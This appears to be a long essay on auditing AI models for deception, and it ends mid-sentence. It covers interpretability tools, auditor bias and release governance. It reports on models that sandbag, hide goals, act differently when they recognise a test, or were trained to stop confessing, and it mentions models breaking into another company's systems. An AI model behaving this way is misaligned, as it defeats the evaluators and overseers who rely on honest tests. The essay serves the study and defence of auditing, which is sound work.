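Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them on their own but did not improve the agent's results. Sometimes the agent didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation without help, the agent never tried it.

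The tools could also distract the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. When the agent had summaries from the testing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal.

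At other times the agent had the right clue and misread it. One model became increasingly excited as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery. For the model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder found a pattern related to the format of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests.

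A human specialist might have followed up that clue, so we can't infer from these failures how well people would do. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But people also have to think of the right explanation before they can check it, and an auditor with a favourite theory may easily fit a vague label to it.

The autoencoder did help in one case. Some models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when they discussed particular laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed patterns about regulation and criticism of government. Until it saw those patterns, the agent had no particular reason to ask about AI policy. An auditor needs this sort of help with problems she hasn't thought of. However, two tools that did not use activations did even better, with 15 successes each.

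Results like these also depend on how researchers make the test models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from another collection. One of their tools, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of a network into words. It revealed hidden behaviours better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool might therefore look worse on a damaged test model than on a real one. But the opposite can also happen, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations that a real model might not have.

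### Where the tools changed a conclusion

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. An auditor who hoped that training had worked could have accepted that result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's researchers then found the direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the 0% result had come at least partly from the model recognising the tests.

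This is good evidence that a tool can correct a mistaken expectation, but the 8% comes from an altered model, and *AuditBench* showed that altering activations can produce false confessions. The useful comparison is with the same model after a random change of the same size. If random changes produced as much misbehaviour, the 8% would be weak evidence about test awareness.

Anthropic also used the tool that turns activations into sentences in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. In an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it. They could succeed even without the model's training data,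 whereas the human team that lacked training data in Anthropic's earlier game had failed.

Even single neurons may be more useful than the BERT study suggested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and by what they contributed to the model's output. The second criterion matters because the BERT illusion arose from looking only at what activated a neuron. The chosen neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

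The leading interpretability teams have become more modest about what they can explain. Google DeepMind's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems where it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

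Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in its production monitors. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and UK AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. If transcripts become less informative before researchers have measured how often the tools are wrong, more auditors will get worrying signals from tools they don't know how far to trust, as UK AISI's team did with Cedar.

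## Do seniority and a stake in the release change the verdict?

An auditor who gets a worrying signal from a tool she only half trusts usually can't stop a release herself. She has to convince people above her, who may have more to lose from a delay. Research on other groups has found that people with more power tend to take less advice, and that experts' judgements can lean towards the side that hired them. No published experiment appears to have tested either effect on the staff of AI companies, so applying these findings to them is an inference. Company documents do show who makes the decisions and how much outside reviewers get to see.

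### Rank and advice

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Doctorates, years of experience and access to secret information made almost no difference to accuracy. Better-known experts were less well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were a poorer match for how often the events happened. But fame isn't the same as rank. Journalists may prefer guests who make bold predictions, in which case boldness could explain both the fame and the errors.

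*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, working professionals who rated themselves as more powerful were rated by their coworkers as less ready to take advice. The other three studies used advice-taking tasks, and in two of them the researchers manipulated participants' power. In all three, participants with more power took less advice, which seemed to be because power made them more confident. In the last study, they also gave less accurate final answers.

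Suppose a research director thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the auditor who tested it says 60%. If he moves a fifth of the way towards her figure, he ends up at 20%, and if he moves halfway, at 35%. A company that holds back any model above 25% would release this one in the first case but not the second.

Feeling powerful may lead the director to discount even a specialist's advice. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012) found that most participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices', but those who felt powerful discounted both. However, an experiment can make someone feel powerful for only a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for running a company. The coworker ratings come from real workplaces, but they don't show whether power leads people to ignore advice or whether confident people who ignore advice get promoted more often.

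Feeling like an expert might have a similar effect. Victor Ottati and colleagues (2015) reported in six experiments that people who felt like experts became more closed-minded, which they called the earned dogmatism effect. They proposed that people who see themselves as experts feel entitled to be dogmatic because society allows experts to be. Robert Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated some of the experiments and found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel like experts. The result is too fragile to conclude much from it about a senior researcher with 15 years of real expertise.

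There is also a good case for trusting senior people's judgment. They have seen more projects fail, and they may remember a model that passed every test and then misbehaved in use. This experience helps only if they found out about the failures, which auditors of deception rarely do. Power may also protect people from pressure. In experiments by Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2008), powerful participants conformed less to other people's opinions. A director who is hard to persuade may ignore a sales team's pressure to release the model quickly, as well as a good auditor's advice.

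Senior people can also stop a release, and that power is worth more than a correct opinion without authority. Treutlein and colleagues report that in the sabotage game at Anthropic, Sam Bowman wrote of the three saboteurs that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". His wording suggests that even an auditor who is more than 97% sure has to persuade someone else.

In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the very low ones. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers outranked the engineers, but they also had a launch schedule to defend, so this case can't separate the effect of seniority from the effect of wanting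 to launch.

### Who the expert works for

The best evidence on how interests affect judgment comes from an experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of them to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

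The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 73% chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate that offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert would. The chance would be 50% if the side made no difference.

The experts used two scoring systems, one of which was a psychopathy checklist that requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse. The other mostly counts facts, such as an offender's age and previous convictions. Which side had hired the experts affected their checklist scores more. An alignment audit contains both kinds of question. An auditor's preferences have much more room to influence a judgement about whether a model meant to mislead than a count of the runs in which it gave a false account of its actions.

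This is stronger evidence than the small fingerprint experiments, because the researchers assigned more than 100 professionals to the two sides. But nobody scored the files for a neutral party, so the results don't show whether one side's experts were biased or both were. Courts are also adversarial, and an expert may feel she should help her side, whereas an auditor at an AI company is supposed to find problems with her employer's product. Her role could weaken the effect or make her less alert to it.

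A company hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts, and can replace that firm. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes that honest auditors in this position give way a little at a time and do not realise how compromised they have become, a process it calls moral seduction. For example, an auditor who accepts a generous estimate one year would have to admit her own mistake to reject it the next. Many people had blamed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s on corrupt individuals instead.

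That paper supports its theory with evidence from elsewhere, not with a new test of auditors. Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman ran a relevant experiment, reported in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). People's judgements moved towards the interests of the party they were affiliated with, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements were about as slanted as their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said. If AI auditors are the same, asking them to be honest won't help much, because they already believe the judgements they report.

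### Who decides at the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, who answers for the company's commercial success, makes the final decision or designates someone to make it. Whoever makes the decision also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

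The framework mainly covers dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and addresses deception only indirectly. One argument OpenAI can make for releasing a highly capable model is that it has shown few enough signs of deception or scheming. If the company suspects sandbagging, testers should find a way around it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real abilities. This rule is sensible, but it takes effect only once someone has taken the suspicion seriously.

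Two other passages leave room for commercial interests. The advisory group should aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would be making that last judgement while losing customers to the rival.

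These rules may not last, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still refers readers to the older document to find out who decides. The framework describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

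In November, OpenAI added more points at which someone can object. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The earlier review matters because a deceptive model could do damage inside the company, and because a manager who has not yet announced a launch has less to lose by postponing it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal.

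In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who then informed the board. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 left approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Both policies, like OpenAI's, dealt mostly with dangerous abilities. At all three companies, insiders weigh the evidence of deception at the last stage.

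An interest in the release can change a decision even when it changes nobody's beliefs. Suppose that holding back a harmless model costs 10 units and releasing a deceptive one does 190 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that the model is deceptive, holding it back is better when

190*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which is true for any *p* above 5%. But if the company itself would bear only 30 of the 190 units, its own interest favours release until *p* reaches 25%. An auditor could report an honest and accurate 15%, and a self-interested company would still release the model.

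### What outsiders may see

Outside reviewers have no product to sell to the public, but they depend on the developer for access to its models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single access point with other testers, and their use of it was capped, so they couldn't run large evaluations in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he said.

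This is direct testimony about people who test AI models, and it describes the sort of pressure Moore and colleagues wrote about. It shows that testers have a reason to be gentle, but not that any of them has softened a verdict. Lack of time is probably the more certain harm. UK AISI's auditors cleared a sandbagging model after 240 person-hours partly because they ran out of time to train it on the right task, and more independence would not have helped them.

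Since September, the companies have begun to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with some of an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on the basis that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face well before that stage, during internal testing, so a check of the final version could not have caught it.

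Anthropic has made the most far-reaching promises. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

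METR had already seen more than the public. For an earlier review, it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable (METR, 2026). For another, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers who can't check the hidden passages can still learn whether an outsider thinks they matter.

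OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of the evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

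Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out rules about what Apollo's team can look at. Apollo also won the right to explain those limits publicly, and has already used it. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Transluce's smaller task is to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

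Google appears in only one of these arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside four companies, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

| Outside reviewer | Developer | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought | Assessment window of four weeks |
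| METR, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Six people on site, with internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research, announced November 2026 | OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | Set rules of access, which Apollo says OpenAI narrowed |
| Transluce, announced November 2026 | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Only OpenAI's alignment tests after training |

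Money is a separate problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion of their own money in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But because Anthropic also pays for the evaluations, Accenture may be reluctant to report anything that could lose it the client. Accounting firms have the same problem with the companies they audit.

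AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so an internal auditor usually fails the independence test that Anthropic sets for outsiders. If owning shares is reason enough to doubt an outsider's verdict, it is also a reason to doubt hers, though she may still be right and knows the models far better than most outsiders do.

Better access may not help much if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises about embedded evaluation. OpenAI's governance framework says only that the company "may" seek the views of outside experts, and a senior person inclined to discount advice is free to discount theirs.

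### When senior staff choose to wait

Some senior staff have acted against their company's commercial interest. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He explained that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

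The delay is evidence that a stake in the product does not always decide the matter. It also supports the case for senior people, since no junior auditor could have ordered it.

But the delay may have hurt the company less than six weeks of lost time suggests. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes help it attract customers. He also wants governments to require all developers to pace themselves, and a company that has already slowed down is a more convincing advocate for that. Caution and self-interest can therefore both favor a delay. This doesn't imply that his reasons were insincere, but it does mean that the delay doesn't show what he would do when the two clearly conflict.

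The delay also differed from a verdict on deception. Amodei decided that the company's general standards were too low for the next model, and he did not have to accept an auditor's disputed finding that a finished model, with a launch date and waiting customers, was lying. A closer case came in April, when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but it did so because of the model's abilities, which are easier to demonstrate than its aims.

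OpenAI has also accepted delays. In August 2026, it paused a major training run over cybersecurity risks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and its stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses followed indisputable incidents. They show that senior staff will act on clear evidence, but an auditor who suspects deception will often be only 60% confident, with a few odd transcripts as evidence.

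### A stake in finding deception

Safety researchers have interests too, and some of these favour concluding that a model is deceptive. A paper that reports scheming gets more attention than one that reports none. A researcher who has warned about deception for ten years would like to have been right. Some evaluators also sell related products. Apollo Research, for example, studies scheming and offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which people are more likely to want if they believe that AI agents misbehave.

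In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, the experts' scores leaned towards the side that had hired them. By analogy, an auditor working for the developer might lean towards trust, but an auditor who is independent of the developer isn't necessarily neutral either. One working for a group that campaigns against AI, for example, might lean towards suspicion.

The evidence about AI auditors is thin and mixed. UK AISI's team raised three false alarms in the first phase of its game, but nobody on the team would have gained if a particular model had been guilty. Bowman saw some red flags but did not accuse either harmless model. UK AISI has published findings of no sabotage in several Claude models, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only alarming results. These cases suggest that professional auditors can resist the temptation to report alarming results, at least in an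 institute with a reputation to protect.

A false alarm is also more likely to come to light before release. If an outside evaluator accuses a model of deception, the developer has good reason to rerun the test, look for a bug and publish the answer. The developer has no such reason to check a pass, and the evaluator would have to reopen a verdict that everyone was happy with. So even if the two kinds of stake were equally strong, misses would probably go uncorrected more often than false alarms. That would change only if the person deciding also wanted to find deception, which is unlikely in a company that wants to sell the model.

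Researchers could test this on AI auditors with Murrie and colleagues' design. They could give 100 auditors the same transcripts, tell half that the developer had commissioned the review and half that a group opposed to the release had, and compare the two groups' credences. A third group, working for a neutral body, would provide a baseline for showing which group's credences had shifted.

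## Which procedures make a verdict depend less on the person judging?

Trying to be fair won't remove a bias that an auditor can't see, and her superiors may also have a stake in the outcome. A company can instead change how it reaches a verdict. Researchers have tested several such changes, though rarely on people who audit AI models. Training reduces some biases on tests but seems to have only a modest effect on real decisions. Hiding irrelevant information and adding reviewers who use different methods probably help more, because neither requires auditors to notice their own bias. The most useful step may be to slip models whose correct verdict is already known into ordinary audits, since otherwise a company can hardly tell whether its other remedies work.

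### Training people about bias

Early training programmes often improved people's reasoning about one kind of problem without helping them much with others. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had more success with a single session. In their first experiment, 83 people in Pittsburgh watched a 30-minute video about three biases and 160 played a computer game for about an hour. The players searched for a missing neighbour and faced choices designed to bring out the biases. After each level, the game showed them how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems.

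One of the three biases the game addressed was confirmation bias, which is closely related to myside bias. People with this bias test an idea by looking for evidence that would support it, and the game taught players to look for evidence against it as well. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model lies whenever it expects no check. Following the game's advice, the auditor would search the unchecked conversations for honest answers as well as lies.

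The table gives the effect sizes, which are roughly the fall in each bias in standard deviations.

| Bias | Game, right after | Game, eight weeks later | Video, right after | Video, eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Right after the session, people who had watched the video recognised the biases better than people who had played the game, but were more prone to the biases themselves. A lecture followed by a quiz would therefore be a poor way to train auditors. The game probably worked better because it gave players practice with feedback.

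The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice or from learning which answers the researchers wanted. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, largely avoided both problems. They studied 290 business students in Paris who had signed up to play the same game and also worked on a business case in class. The students did not know the two were connected. Because of the timetable, 182 had played the game before they saw the case and 108 had not.

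The case is modelled on the decision to launch *Challenger*. The student runs a motor racing team and has to decide whether to race on a cold day. A graph of the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed looks inconclusive. Only a student who compares it with a second graph, of races without a failure, can see that the engine is almost certain to fail. Of the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained. That is about one better decision for every seven or eight people trained. The paper's current abstract gives the relative reduction as 19%, which fits these shares, although early copies said 29%.

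The students chose their own training sessions, so better decision makers may have signed up earlier. But the difference was larger, 48.0% against 72.7%, among students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. The benefit also seemed to last, since students who trained six or seven weeks before the case did not do significantly worse than those who trained within the 11 days before it.

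Even so, most of the trained students made the wrong choice. Auditors can make the same mistake if they study only the transcripts in which a model misbehaved. To find out what sets off the misbehaviour, they also have to look at the transcripts in which it behaved well.

Professional risk analysts are a closer match for auditors than students are. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave 40 minutes of training to analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to master's students in related subjects. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field. This result is more favourable to expertise than most of the research on intelligence, although the government may have picked people who were already careful thinkers.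 Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, but neither had an untrained group for comparison.

The analysts' blind spots were about as large as the students'. The training also shrank the blind spots a little, but the people whose blind spots shrank most did not show a larger drop in confirmation bias than the others. An auditor who has learned to admit her bias may therefore read transcripts just as one-sidedly as before.

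Reviews of the field are less encouraging than these experiments. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of training for students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen trained student would show less bias than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. None of the trials was clearly free of methodological problems. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and only one of these looked for an effect on a different task in a realistic setting.

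Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias* (2026) reports that a semester of training reduced several common biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations for up to 16 months, compared with philosophy classes without it. An hour of training is short enough to be worth giving to every auditor, but people with large blind spots may gain little from it, and nobody has shown that it makes verdicts about AI models more accurate.

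### Considering the opposite

An auditor can also follow a rule each time she judges a model, so she doesn't have to remember a course. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested such a rule in two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence on social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, instructions to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense if people already believe they are being fair, because telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do.

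In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested a short version on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants saw either a low or a high number that could serve as an anchor, then decided how many days staff should have to answer a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance. Before answering, some had to write down two reasons why the number was inappropriate.

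| Judgement | After a low number | After a high number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer, no reasons | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to answer, two reasons | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.5 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.9 |

Writing the reasons closed about a third of the gap in one task and nearly half in the other, which is a good result for a minute's work. But the instructions told participants whether the number was too low or too high, so some of them may have just adjusted their answers in that direction. An auditor can't be given the same hint, because nobody knows in advance which way she is wrong.

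Asking people for more reasons can make their judgments more biased. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Listing ten increased hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable all along. People found it hard to think of ten and probably concluded that there weren't many alternatives.

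An auditor could write down two reasons why the opposite verdict might be right, then a test that would distinguish between the verdicts. In the UK AISI game, this rule might have led the auditors to write that Yew could be as weak as it looked. They still would not have known whether that was true, and an auditor under pressure could write two poor reasons and move on. A colleague who holds the opposite view would probably supply better ones.

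### Judging before hearing the story

A fingerprint examiner who studies a suspect's clear print first may start to see its features in the smudged mark from the crime scene. This circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's mistake about Brandon Mayfield. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) explains that the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a fixed order of work, at least partly because an official investigation had criticised this reasoning.

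He recommends linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the mark and records her judgement and how confident she is before she sees the suspect's print. She may then revise her analysis, but only within set limits, and she must document any changes. A documented change can still be biased, but a reviewer can at least see that she made it after looking at the suspect's print.

An expanded version covers evidence of any kind. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, should look at the disputed document before she sees any of the suspect's handwriting. In Dror's example, a detective should watch the camera footage before reading the eyewitness statements.

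Much of the evidence for this procedure is indirect. It comes from experiments, some of them small, in which context swayed examiners. The evidence about hiding a colleague's verdict is more direct. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes the only study of how firearms examiners check each other's work. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high when she did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if examiners who don't know the conclusion disagree in 20% of cases, those who know it would disagree in about 5%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

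The study used real casework, where the right answer is usually uncertain, so it doesn't show that the examiners who disagreed were right. But a second opinion that defers to the first adds little, and it misleads anyone who counts it as independent support. A company that wants an independent check on a senior auditor should therefore have a junior colleague judge the model before hearing the senior auditor's opinion.

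A model audit could follow the same principle in four steps:

1. The auditor reads transcripts without the names of the model or its developer, mixed with transcripts from other models. She can see the instructions that the model received, because she can't recognise role-play without them. She records a credence.
2. She learns which transcripts belong together, runs her own tests and records a new credence.
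3. She sees the scores from automated tools and the details of how the developer trained the model, and records any change with a reason.
4. She reads her colleagues' verdicts and discusses them.

The auditor never needs to know the release date. Blinding will often be imperfect, since an auditor who has worked with a company's models for years may recognise their style. Companies also can't hide everything from their own staff. An outside auditor who has never used the model may be easier to blind.

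The procedure could also deprive auditors of information they need. Forensic examiners have long argued that knowing about a case makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply, which used a statistical model of forensic decisions. Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to accept a weaker resemblance as a match, and Thompson showed that lowering the standard for a match even slightly can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

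Evidence can also be double-counted when someone else combines it. Suppose an auditor hears that an outside evaluator has cleared a model, relaxes her scrutiny, and clears it too. The director who reads both reports thinks he has two independent verdicts, but he has counted the evaluator's opinion twice. He is better placed than the auditor to combine the verdicts, as long as she reached hers independently.

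Judges need some context, though. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, the training data revealed the model's hidden objective, so it makes sense to delay such information for a day or two, but not to withhold it.

### Putting predictions on record

An auditor can explain almost any result after she has seen it. She has less room to do this if, before running a test, she writes down what she expects from a deceptive model, what she expects from an honest one, and how much each result would change her credence that the model is deceptive. If she expects the same result from both, the test isn't worth running.

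The UK AISI auditors could have applied this rule to their experiment with varied prompts by writing down that a sandbagging model should improve by at least 10 points with some prompts and a harmless one should not. They could then have tested this on the small model they knew was harmless. If the prediction had failed, they would have had reason to doubt the method before using it to conclude that any model was sandbagging.

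Written credences also allow a company to score its auditors, but the scoring rule has to reward honesty. The 90% bar in the UK AISI game rewarded exaggeration, but the Brier score does not. If an auditor believes that the chance of deception is *p* and reports *q*, her expected score for that model is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, and the last term is zero only when the auditor reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%.

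An auditor needs to be well calibrated, but other people also have to be able to check her reasons. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a referee also rated how clearly the auditing team's evidence supported each accusation, and the team needed at least 4 out of 7 to win. A company could ask someone who knows neither the auditor nor the model to rate the auditor's evidence in the same way.

### Planting models with known answers

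Companies can't score their auditors' accuracy without knowing the right answer, and in real audits they seldom know it. A company could mix prepared models, some deceptive and some harmless, into its auditors' ordinary work without telling them which models were tests. It could then count misses and false alarms under the usual deadlines and with the usual hopes about the release. An auditing game can't measure the effect of those hopes when everyone knows it is a game.

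The people who prepare the models need a strict definition of the right answer. At UK AISI, a model counted as sandbagging only if the secret password raised its score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the increase. A harmless model was not allowed to score more than 5 points below the model it came from on any test, because researchers have no reliable way to tell a lost ability from a hidden one.

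Sheshadri and colleagues have already released their Llama model with the hidden aim, along with its training data. An automated questioner initially got the model to reveal its aim, but they then trained it against confessing until the questioner almost never succeeded, even when they told it the aim. A company could use the data to build easier and harder versions of the same case. But auditors who have read about this model might recognise it, so a company would also need secret cases of its own.

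A few planted models would not be enough to measure an auditor's skill. If she misses 8 of 20 deceptive models, her miss rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If she misses 40 of 100, the interval still runs from about 30% to 50%. UK AISI's team spent 240 hours on five models, so 100 similar audits would take 4,800 hours, or two to three years of full-time work for one person.

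Planting single transcripts takes far fewer resources than planting whole models. An auditor could judge several hundred transcripts in a few weeks, which would measure how well she reads them but not how well she designs tests. A company could then reserve whole planted models for its audit teams and combine the results over several years.

The share of planted cases matters too. If half of the models auditors see are deceptive, the auditors will learn to expect deception and may accuse more models than they would in ordinary work. If only 1 in 50 is deceptive, the company will need a long time to collect enough cases to measure how well the auditors detect deception. Varying the share without telling the auditors would help, but the staff who make release decisions need to know which models were planted.

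Planted models may also be easier to catch than models that became deceptive by accident during training, which may show different signs. If auditors miss many planted models, the company has good reason to worry about its real audits, but it learns less if they catch nearly all of them.

### Checking automated detectors against people

People can read only a small share of the transcripts, so audits depend on programs and AI models to label the rest. These detectors can make serious errors that their totals don't reveal and more data won't correct. For example, if a test asks a model to fill an empty file and the detector checks the file after every step, it may record a violation after the first step, before the model has had a chance to write anything. Another detector might count only secret sabotage, and so give the same score to a model that openly objected to a harmful plan and a model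 that ignored it.

Reading some transcripts by hand would reveal both, but the readers have to label them before they see the detector's output. Otherwise they may follow it, like the firearms examiners who had heard the first verdict. At least two people should label each transcript separately, since they may disagree about what counts as deception. The detector's developers can use some of the labelled transcripts to improve it, but should test the final version on ones they haven't used.

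Simple agreement is a poor measure when deception is rare. If people label 10 of 100 transcripts as deceptive, a detector that never flags anything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

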